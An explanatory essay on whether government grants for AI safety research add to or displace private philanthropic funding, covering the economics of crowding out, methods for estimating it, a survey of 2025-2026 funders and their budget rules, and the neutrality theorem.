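# Public research grants and private funding of AI safety: would public money add research or replace existing funders?

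## What crowding out means and how it is measured

AI safety research is technical work on preventing harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment (getting systems to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and security. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, divides the field by stage into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them and intervening after deployment. A few philanthropies and the companies that train the most capable models have paid for most of this work, and governments have begun to pay as well. In October 2026 the British government promised an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems and researches their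 risks (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The textbook reason for public research grants is that private funders buy too little research, because it benefits people who never paid for it and needs a lot of fixed spending up front. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, applies that reasoning to exploratory safety research and concludes that grants remain essential. This is a good argument that the field needs more money, but it doesn't establish that a government grant would increase the total. Foundations may see a well-funded field and turn to other causes, or they may take the grant as a sign that the field is worth joining. Nobody has measured which of these happens in AI safety, so the evidence has to come from other fields, such as industrial research and charity.

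Economists say that public money crowds out private money when private funders spend less on research because it has arrived, and crowds it in when they spend more because it has arrived. The word "because" causes most of the trouble. The size of the reaction is the private response, written β: the change in private research spending caused by one extra public dollar. Additionality is the change in total research spending per public dollar, which is the public dollar itself plus the reaction:

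additionality = 1 + β

- With β = −1, 1 − 1 = 0. Private funders withdraw a dollar for every public dollar, and total spending stays where it was.
- With β = −0.5, 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, so each public dollar adds fifty cents.
- With β = 0, 1 + 0 = 1. Private funders do not react.
- With β = +0.33, 1 + 0.33 = 1.33. Private funders add thirty-three cents of their own.

A programme can therefore be useful despite some crowding out. Each additional dollar of research costs the public 1/(1 + β) dollars, or $2 at β = −0.5 and $10 at β = −0.9.

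Published estimates use several scales that are easy to confuse. Some economists report β, and others report 1 + β. *Estimating the additionality of R&D subsidies using proposal evaluation data* (Henningsen, Hægeland and Møen, 2012) reports 1 + β for Norwegian companies, and its best estimate of 1.15 means β = +0.15. Other economists report an elasticity, the percentage change in private spending for a one per cent change in public spending. Multiplying the elasticity by the ratio of private to public spending gives β. An elasticity of 0.1 means β = 0.5 in a field with five private dollars for each public one, but only 0.1 in a field with equal amounts of both.

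### How public money pushes private money out or draws it in

Public grants can displace private money when a foundation that was about to support a project learns that the government will pay for it, and keeps its money. Under strict assumptions, the neutrality theorem, a standard result in the economics of giving, predicts that donors will cut their giving by the full amount of the public grant. A company can also save its own money when a grant covers work it would have done anyway. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) points out that public agencies sometimes encourage this. An agency under pressure to show successes will lean towards projects with high private returns, which firms were most likely to finance themselves.

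Recipients can also cause crowding out. A nonprofit with a three-year government grant may stop writing proposals to foundations, so its private income falls even though no donor has changed their mind about it. Payne (2009), in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, attributed part of the crowding out among charities to the charities themselves.

Public grants can also crowd out private research by raising pay, which is harder to spot because private budgets need not shrink. If the supply of qualified researchers cannot grow quickly, extra money bids up their salaries and each private dollar buys less research. David and colleagues warned that studies of whole economies count this rise in prices as a rise in research. Public grants can therefore displace private research even when β, measured in dollars, is zero.

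A grant can instead attract private funding by acting as a signal. David and colleagues gave the example of a start-up whose government contract leads outside financiers to charge it a smaller risk premium. A grant can also pay fixed costs. Once public money has paid to build test facilities and assemble a specialised team, later projects cost less to run, including privately funded ones.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a grant fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explained that its gift created no new selection process and let the fund support more "already-vetted, high-quality projects". The public body had already paid to solicit and review proposals, so OpenAI's money could go to additional research. We don't know what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the money, so the case shows that the mechanism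 is plausible but provides little evidence about β.

The last route is through findings and trained people. A published method or a newly qualified researcher makes further projects worth funding, both for the original recipient and for others. Toole's own work on American pharmaceuticals estimated that companies respond to public basic research after six to eight years. *Heart of Darkness* (David and Hall, 2000) separates the direct effects of public spending, which work through the market for researchers and equipment, from the indirect effects of new knowledge. A study that follows budgets for two years will probably detect the direct effects and miss most of the indirect ones.

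### Why a raw correlation misleads

If AI safety groups with government grants also raise the most private money, the grants may be attracting private funding (crowding in), or they may have no effect and both kinds of funder may simply prefer the same groups. Selection bias is the error that arises when grant winners would have differed from losers even without the grant. It can be large. Henningsen and colleagues observed that subsidised firms typically do more research than average to begin with, so a plain regression of research spending on subsidies greatly overstates the subsidies' effect.

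Common causes can also distort estimates of crowding out. Payne described voters who care about poverty and therefore both give to charities and elect politicians who fund poverty programmes, and natural disasters that bring in state and federal money together. In AI, an alarming incident could lead a ministry and a foundation to increase their funding in the same month. The Alignment Project's first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, and the UK AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* lists public bodies, philanthropies and companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic as its backers. The government may have drawn the others in, or they may have already decided to spend more on alignment and found the project a convenient way to do it.

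The bias can also make grants look worse than they are. If a government deliberately funds groups that no foundation will support, public and private funding will be negatively correlated even though no funder has withdrawn money. Errors in subsidy records also bias estimates, usually towards zero. Henningsen and colleagues found that the subsidies firms reported differed so much from those the granting agency reported that they suspected measurement error was a bigger problem than selection in data that follow firms over time.

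### Three ways to isolate the effect

All three designs are meant to estimate what private funders would have done without the grant. In an invented example, Northgate, a well-known safety group, raises $900,000 a year from private funders, and Southfield, a new one, raises $300,000. The government gives Northgate a $200,000 grant. The following year Northgate raises $950,000 privately, while Southfield, which has no grant, raises $400,000.

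In the second year, Northgate, the group with the grant, received $550,000 more private money than the other group, so a raw comparison gives β = 550/200 = +2.75. This estimate is not credible because Northgate already had much more private money before the grant.

Fixed effects deal with this by comparing each group with itself. The regression that Payne sets out has the form

private funding = α + β × public funding + other measured factors + error

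for each group in each year. The fixed effect gives every group its own α, which absorbs whatever lasts, such as reputation, location or the quality of the founders. Northgate's private income rose by $50,000, so β becomes 50/200 = +0.25. Economists usually add a constant for each year as well, to absorb whatever affected everyone. Southfield gained $100,000 in the same year without any grant. If Northgate would have gained as much, its $50,000 was a shortfall of $50,000, and β = −50/200 = −0.25. One set of accounts has now shown strong crowding in, mild crowding in and mild crowding out.

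The estimate can be biased by anything else that changed for one group when it received the grant. Suppose Northgate made a breakthrough that would have brought in an extra $150,000 without the grant. Then β is really (50 − 150)/200 = −0.5. Groups do tend to apply when they have an unusually good idea, and firms may step up their research beforehand to qualify. The size of this bias depends on the data. Henningsen and colleagues had reviewers' grades for each Norwegian proposal and found, to their surprise, that grades varied mostly between firms and little within a firm over time, so fixed effects seem to have removed most of the selection there. That is reassuring about established companies, but I would not rely on it for two-year-old AI safety groups, whose quality can change quickly.

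An instrumental variable is something that shifts public funding and can affect private funding only through that shift. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews Einiö's studies of Finnish firms, which use an EU rule that gives thinly populated regions relatively more research grant money. Suppose a similar rule gave safety groups in such regions $80,000 more public money on average than comparable groups elsewhere, and they raised $20,000 less from private funders. Then β = −20/80 = −0.25, and the quality of individual groups does not affect the estimate, because the rule does not choose groups for their quality. The rule must change public funding substantially, which is easy to check. Whether it affects private funding in any other way is mostly a matter of argument, and the method fails if a foundation also favours remote regions. Good instruments are rare, and no obvious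 one exists yet for AI safety.

Regression discontinuity compares applicants just above and just below a funding agency's cutoff. If the agency funds proposals that reviewers score at 70 or more out of 100, applicants with 71 and 69 are probably much alike except for the grant. If those just above the cutoff receive $200,000 and raise $440,000 privately, while those just below raise $500,000 privately, then β = −60/200 = −0.3. The estimate holds only for applicants near the cutoff, but it is still useful to a government considering a larger programme, because the proposals it would fund next are those just below the cutoff.

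The practical difficulties are greater. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), written for the UK's main public research funder, stresses that the agency must apply its cut-off strictly and that enough applicants must fall close to it. Henningsen and colleagues gave up on using the method in Norway because the many sub-programmes had different and unclear thresholds and each proposal carried several grades. A fund with some 60 awards, like the Alignment Project, would have few applicants within a couple of points of its cut-off, probably too few to distinguish a β of −0.3 from zero. A lottery among good proposals would give a cleaner estimate than any of these designs, but Frontier Economics searched for randomised trials of research programmes and found only one.

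### One recipient or the whole field

Even a perfect comparison of grant winners and losers can mismeasure crowding out across the field if a funder moves money between them. Suppose a single foundation gives Northgate and Southfield $250,000 each. The government then gives Northgate $200,000, and the foundation moves $100,000 from Northgate to Southfield in response. Northgate now has $150,000 of private money and Southfield has $350,000. This $200,000 gap equals the grant, so the comparison gives β = −1, or full crowding out. But the foundation still spends $500,000 on AI safety, so for the field β = 0 and the whole grant is additional.

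The comparison can also err in the opposite direction. If the grant works as a signal and the foundation moves $100,000 from other groups to Northgate, the comparison shows β = +1, but the field has again gained nothing beyond the grant. Klette, Moen and Griliches (1999) point out in *Do Subsidies to Commercial R&D Reduce Market Failures?* that public programmes may also affect firms that receive no support, which makes it hard to construct a valid control group. Such reshuffling seems likely in AI safety, where a handful of funders know most of the applicants.

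In data on whole industries or countries, money that moves between recipients cancels out. David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results, of which 11 showed private spending falling on balance when public spending rose. These included 9 of the 19 results for firms or single laboratories, but only 2 of the 14 for industries or countries. The difference could mean that knowledge spreading between firms outweighs the displacement inside them. The review offered two less encouraging explanations that would fit equally well. Governments and companies may both be responding to the same new scientific opportunities, and public money may be raising scientists' pay.

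β measures how much money the field has, not how much research that money produces or how well it is spent. Fornaro's review of roughly the past twenty years of studies found that public support clearly raises private research spending, while its effects on patents and productivity are less certain and can take years to appear. Relabelling may explain part of this difference, as one study of Chinese tax incentives found that firms reclassified other expenses as research. A safety grant that requires matching funds could tempt a company to do the same, because safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product testing. The private spending lost to crowding out may also have been worth little. David and Hall noted that firms racing each other can overspend on near-identical projects, in which case some crowding out does no harm, though they thought the evidence for such waste was thin.

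### The review that set the terms

Attempts to estimate β date from 1957, when David Blank and George Stigler compared American manufacturers with and without government research contracts. Across 1,564 firms, they found signs that public money replaced private research. When they kept only firms that did some research, this substitution almost vanished, and among firms with more than 5,000 employees, public money instead seemed to add to private research. Similar studies followed for four decades. A 2000 review in *Research Policy* by Paul David and colleagues is the usual starting point for the modern literature because it examined why the results of those studies differed.

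David and colleagues called the findings "ambivalent", but objected more to how the question was framed than to the statistics. Each study implies an experiment in which a government changes something and private funders respond, and most authors had never specified which one. Giving one firm a grant is a different experiment from raising a national research budget, which moves salaries. A contract, under which an agency buys results it needs, differs from a grant because it can also signal that the government will buy the eventual product. David and colleagues doubted that a single true β lay behind all of these and declined to average the estimates. Later studies have better data and lean towards crowding in, but Fornaro cautions that journals may favour positive results, and the older objection still holds for anyone who applies an estimate from one setting to another.

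Crowding out in AI safety may depend on the form public funding takes. An extra £120 million for a government institute that employs its own researchers competes with private employers for staff. Grants of £27 million from a fund that companies and philanthropies pay into give private funders a place to put their money and perhaps a reason to stop running their own grant programmes. Estimating β for either would require specifying the recipients, the private funders who might react and how many years they have to do so.

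## List the existing funders and how each sets its budget

Any estimate of β for AI safety needs a baseline, the private spending that would have happened without the grant. To build one, an evaluator lists the funders, records what each has spent and plans to spend, and notes what limits its budget. Only a few of the funders are large, so the list is short. But their combined spending will more than triple between 2025 and 2026 if this year's plans hold, so last year's total is a poor guide to what they would have spent this year without the grant.

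### The funders in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

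The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, entered the field this year. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors on where to give, and the Astralis Foundation pools gifts from more than a dozen donors. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, for Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, runs similar rounds for a wider group of donors. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier companies set up, opened a safety research fund in 2023.

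Except for Coefficient's, the figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as it stood on 1 November. Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, warns that its numbers are often best guesses from public information. Some rest on job adverts or on pages that funders have since deleted, so the fourth column shows how firm each 2026 figure is.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026 ($m) | Status of the 2026 figure | What limits the budget |
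|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000+ | Its own forecast of commitments | Funding bar and staff time |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has stated only "more than $130 million" | Probably staff time |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since deleted | Donors' decisions |
| Macroscopic | 30 | up to 100 | Its ceiling for all its causes | Annual sum |
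| Astralis Foundation | not published | 100 | Plan in an August job advert, with over 60 already raised | Donors' decisions |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34 | 64 | Expected payments from its main round | Two donors, after expert review |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | 45 | Expected first round, results unpublished | Donors, some of them conditional |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate | Probably a sum for each call |
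| Frontier Model Forum fund | not published | no new grants | Apparently winding down | One-off pot of about 10 |
| Total of known figures | 485 | about 1,780 | | |

The table leaves out the safety research that frontier companies do in-house.

Two public programmes also fund AI safety work. The British government has pledged an additional £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which does not belong in the total. Not all of the £120 million is for research, because the institute also tests models before release, and little of it can have been spent in 2026, because it was promised in late October. In the United States, AI Forge funds university research on interpretability, control,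 robustness and assurance. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it, with help from the government's AI testing centre. According to Manifund, its second cycle offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, so it would take more than a hundred of them to match the British sum.

The baseline has to be a forecast of private spending without the British money, because most of these funders had set out their plans before the Treasury made its announcement. Crediting the whole increase of about $1,294 million between the two years in the table to the British money would wrongly give β = 1,294/161, or about +8, which is far more crowding in than any other field has shown. A usable baseline would take each funder's plans as they stood the day before the announcement and keep a dated copy of them, since funders delete pages.

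### Where the counting goes wrong

Funders' published figures can refer to planned spending, commitments or payments. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience, its name for helping society withstand the risks of AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that the foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year. By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million, less than a fifth of the target, according to an *Inside Philanthropy* report that Manifund cites. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund believes the money never materialised.

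Coefficient Giving reports commitments, some of which cover several years. It recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants come to about $138 million if counted in one year, or about $58 million in each of the first two years if spread evenly. Either method is defensible, but a baseline that counts Coefficient's grants up front and a government's grants year by year will get β wrong even if no funder reacts. Commitments are probably better for measuring reactions, because a funder reacts when it decides on a grant.

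Money that passes between funders is easy to count twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot has since become a grantmaker and gave out about $9 million in 2026, so adding the two funders' grants together may count some dollars twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older fund for small grants, closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. It gave roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. A list of all three funds would count most of that money twice. Recording each dollar under its original donor, and treating later funders as channels, avoids this.

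The money also comes from few independent sources. Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and promised Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. His fortune therefore contributes to three rows of the table, and all three could shrink at once if he concluded that governments were now funding the field adequately.

Unpublished grants cause a larger error. Manifund found that by mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public database listed $287 million of 2026 grants in the two funds that cover AI. Coefficient had committed $352 million to AI work in August alone. The database omits its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's published 2025 total for one of the two funds also fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently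 because it had redated or reclassified some grants. By November, Schmidt Sciences had named no winners from the three calls for proposals it had closed in 2026. An evaluator who measured private spending from such databases could mistake slow publication for crowding out.

Many totals also cover causes other than AI safety. Earlier in 2026, Coefficient Giving's job advert *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026) put the year's expected grants at around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to grant over $1 billion for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, and had also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. The later figure supersedes the advert's, but it still includes fieldbuilding, so Coefficient's spending on research is lower by an unknown amount.

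Coefficient's own totals also don't quite add up. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with chief executive Alexander Berger, put its giving across all causes on track for $2 billion this year. The Next Web (2026) reported that roughly half of this was a one-off $1 billion for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Adding $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity brings the total to about $2.15 billion, before any money for farm animals or science. Coefficient may have raised its plans after the interview, or the AI figure may include commitments that it will pay in later years.

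The OpenAI Foundation's row is the least reliable for the same reason. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for biological and medical datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) covers another $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. Neither sum is for safety research. Within the AI resilience programme, model safety is only one of four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. If the foundation split its first $130 million equally among them, about $33 million would go to model safety, compared with the $250 million in the table. As of November it had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders can't check the actual split. Macroscopic's $100 million ceiling also includes animal welfare and what it calls reason and democracy.

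Funding can also be recorded under the wrong cause. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy funding independent of any financial interest. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. An investment in an AI safety start-up may therefore be recorded as a donation for malaria nets instead of as AI safety funding.

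Companies often give computing power or credits, which they value at their own prices. In October NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, that would put NVIDIA ahead of Lightcone Commons and Schmidt Sciences in the table. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. The credits cost the company only what it spends running the service, and researchers cannot pay salaries with them. If a lab had budgeted $10,000 for such training and received $50,000 in credits, the gift would free $10,000 in cash, and the other $40,000 in credits would be worth whatever the extra experiments are worth to the lab. A cautious baseline lists gifts in kind in a separate column. It should exclude OpenAI's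 $1 billion commitment to cyberdefence because that money will provide AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

### The largest funder's share

In 2025 Coefficient supplied 351 of the 485 million dollars in the table, or 72%. On the 2026 figures its share is 1,000/1,779, or 56%. The choices above move that number a good deal:

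| Counting choice for 2026 | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|
| Figures as in the table | 56% |
| Add Moskovitz's direct gifts ($34m) to Coefficient's | 58% |
| Add five smaller funders that Manifund lists ($73m) | 54% |
| Add those five, and treat Coefficient's $1bn as including $150m of biosecurity | 50% |
| Count only $33m of the OpenAI Foundation's money | 64% |
| Count other funders at what they have shown they can spend | 77% |
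| Count only the grants in Coefficient's public database | 27% |

The 77% figure uses 2025 levels for Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August, and $33 million for the OpenAI Foundation. It favors Coefficient over these funders because it includes Coefficient's forecast in full. The 27% figure is wrong because it compares part of Coefficient's year with the whole of everyone else's, but a careful reader of public databases would arrive at it.

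Whether Coefficient's share is 50%, 77% or somewhere in between, its reaction to a public programme will dominate the private response. It is less certain that its share has fallen since 2025, because four funders (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) account for $650 million of the $779 million in the other rows for 2026, and none of them had published grants on that scale by November.

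### What limits each budget

How a funder responds to public money depends on what was limiting its spending, so the baseline should list each funder's budget rule beside the amount it spends.

Some funders have a fixed sum to give. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million this year. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum's fund was a single pot of money that has nearly run out. If a government pays for a project that one of these funds would have supported, the fund still has the money and must find another use for it.

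Coefficient Giving, by contrast, sets a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. In principle its total spending has no limit, and it aims to keep growing "as long as we keep finding opportunities worth backing", though it also expects to keep rejecting good proposals. Its budget depends on how many projects meet the bar, so it shrinks if a government takes over some of them and nothing else qualifies.

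In practice, staff time seems to limit Coefficient more than the bar does. Coefficient describes staff time as the main thing that keeps it from scaling its impact, and said in a job advert that people were a bigger constraint than funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an essay from Coefficient's own staff, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent. Coefficient made these statements while recruiting, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but its spending fits them. It shortened its investigations, cut the sign-offs on a typical grant to one person besides the investigator, and nearly tripled its commitments within a year. Faster paperwork explains only part of the increase, since Coefficient has also come to expect powerful AI sooner. The OpenAI Foundation may face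 the same limit, as it described its resilience team as "still small" in August and was hiring for 15 roles in November.

Some private funding depends on other funders giving too. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders put in $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between frontier companies. Tallinn will give $5 million outright and up to $5 million more, at $1 for every $2 from other funders, so the prize reaches its maximum if they give $10 million. A public contribution could draw in this matching money if the terms let a government count as another funder.

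Longview and Astralis fit none of these rules well. They spend what their donors agree to give, so their budgets depend on how each donor sets their own giving, and most of the donors are anonymous.

Past spending can also mislead about how a funder sets its budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, which looks like a fixed annual sum. For its main round in 2026 it estimated $14 million to $28 million, then recommended $63 million. A second donor explains only part of the jump, since Tallinn's $34 million alone exceeded the top of the estimate. More likely, the donors chose the amount after seeing the evaluators' recommendations, much as a funder with a bar would.

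Funders also changed their programmes in 2026 for reasons of their own. In September, Coefficient transferred its grants for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot, along with money to run them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, stopped accepting applications for its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and no successor had been named by November. If a government had opened a PhD scheme for AI safety this autumn, the institute's pause would have looked like a clear case of crowding out. Asking funders for their reasons when they make such changes would take little effort and prevent that kind of error.

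### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledges

These sums are small beside the wealth that Anthropic's stock market listing has created. The company's shares sold for $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to technology companies. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. At the last private share price in October, the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A month later, it was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, citing the Associated Press). At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, it would be worth about $118 billion. A 1% change in the share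 price changes the pledge's value by more than $1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

Anthropic described the pledges in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year from 18 November, though they may be able to sell some after about six months.

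Gifts from Anthropic's employees could come sooner. About half the staff take part in the company's donation programme, which matches pledges of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. *TechCrunch* estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95 a share. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some have put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that have no annual payout requirement, so working charities may wait even longer for the money.

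Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company explained that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value. Its examples of what the fund might do were instead large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. It has given no timetable for payments.

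No one knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" what to expect. If the founders gave away 10% of their $112 billion each year, the rate behind a widely quoted forecast of new AI philanthropy, and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.1 billion a year, roughly equivalent to adding a second Coefficient. If a hundredth of it went to AI safety, the gain would be $112 million a year, less than the British government's one-off addition to its institute. Evaluators don't yet have good grounds for choosing between these scenarios, so a 2027 baseline should include both, and a 2026 baseline should exclude the pledges.

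Part of the growth in the 2026 figures is a reaction to private money that has not yet arrived. Coefficient Giving said it is spending faster now partly to prepare the field for a possible wave of new donors, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic, and AsiaOne reports that they moved that investment into a nonprofit last year. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. If AI shares fell sharply, several of the largest budgets in the table could fall too, and people might blame the drop on a public programme that had started in the same months.

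## Predict what philanthropic funders will do with the money that public grants free

A philanthropy that no longer needs to pay for a project may fund the next AI safety project on its list, give the money to a malaria charity, or keep it invested. The money counts as displaced in all three cases, but β turns negative only when it leaves AI safety. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1980s. In the simplest version of their model, a public grant adds no research at all, and working through that version shows what would have to be true for this to happen.

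### The neutrality theorem

In the model, research is a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Each donor cares about what they keep and about the total amount of research, but not about who pays for it. Each chooses a gift while taking the others' gifts as given. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of gifts that no donor wants to change on their own.

Suppose two donors have 100 each, and each wants to make (own consumption) × (total research) as large as possible. If one gives g and the other gives h, the first donor gets

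(100 − g) × (g + h)

This is largest when 100 − g = g + h, so each donor gives until what they keep equals total research. If both do so, 100 − g = 2g, each gives 33.3, and research totals 66.7. Both would be better off if each gave 50, since 50 × 100 = 5,000 is more than 66.7 × 66.7 = 4,444. But a donor who expects the other to give 50 does best by giving only 25. Governments hope to fix this underfunding with grants.

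Now the government taxes each donor 10 and spends the 20 on research. Each donor has 90 left, so the condition becomes 90 − g = 2g + 20. Each gives 23.3, exactly 10 less than before, and total research spending is still 66.7.

| Public programme | Private gifts | Public money | Total research | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | |
| 20, from taxes on the two donors | 46.7 | 20 | 66.7 | −1 |
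| 20, from taxes on other people | 53.3 | 20 | 73.3 | −0.67 |
| 80, from taxes on the two donors | 0 | 80 | 80 | −0.83 |

The tax has no effect because each donor can cut their gift by the amount of the tax and end up where they started. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that donors offset public transfers dollar for dollar until private giving reaches zero. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) gave the general treatment in *On the private provision of public goods*. The example uses multiplication only for convenience. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the exact offset follows from each donor choosing rationally, not from any special formula for their preferences.

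If people who give nothing to research pay the tax instead, the donors cut their gifts to 26.7 each and the total rises to 73.3. So 20 of public money adds only 6.7 to research. The donors pay none of the tax and gain 20 of research funded by others, so they give less and spend more on themselves.

Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, showed that donors fully offset public grants only while no donor's tax exceeds their original gift, which is 33.3 here. If the government taxes each donor 40, they would like to cut their gifts by 40 but can cut only 33.3. Private giving ends, and research rises to 80. The programme adds 13.3, at a public cost of 6 for each extra unit.

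Roberts argued in a 1984 paper on private charity and public transfers that public money had already displaced private charity for the poor in the United States. Private giving to the poor dwindled to almost nothing after federal relief began in the 1930s. Americans kept giving, but mostly to other causes, and total private charity had passed $50 billion by the time of the paper.

### Which assumptions hold in AI safety

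The British taxpayers who will pay for the AI Security Institute's expansion mostly don't donate to AI safety, and the field's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, are Americans. That rules out the route to a β of −1 in which donors cut their gifts by the amount they are taxed. In the example, though, this change alone keeps only a third of the public money from being offset.

The assumption that donors care only about the total has drawn more criticism. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that it implies the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, which does not happen. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, concluded that it has "untenable implications". To fix this, Andreoni supposed that donors also get some private satisfaction from their own giving, which he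 called a "warm glow". A public grant can replace a donor's dollar in the total without giving the donor that satisfaction.

Warm glow can greatly reduce displacement in the example. If each donor now maximises own consumption × total research × own gift, each gives 60 and research totals 120. If the government then taxes each donor 10 and spends the 20 on research, gifts fall to 52.8 each, the total rises to 125.6, and β is −0.72. If other people pay the 20, gifts fall only to 58.8 each, the total rises to 137.6, and β is −0.12. With only warm glow, or with only other people paying, lower gifts still offset about 70% of the public money. With both, they offset 12%. This warm glow is strong, because donors give their own gift the same weight as total research. A weaker one would put β between −0.12 and −0.67 when other people pay.

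Andreoni also tested the theorem in a laboratory, under conditions that favored it. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), 108 economics students played for cash in groups of three. Each had seven tokens to keep or put into a shared fund, and the payoffs were set so that each would contribute three in equilibrium. In the taxed version, two tokens from each player were already in the fund, so the theorem predicts that each would add one more. The fund ended up 0.57 tokens per person larger than in the untaxed groups, so the tax displaced voluntary contributions equal to 71.5% of its amount. Displacement was incomplete even though the fund served no worthy cause, so the students seem to have got something out of contributing. The estimate may be a little low, because taxed players could not take their two tokens back, and displacement rose to 84% in the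 last round that each group played together.

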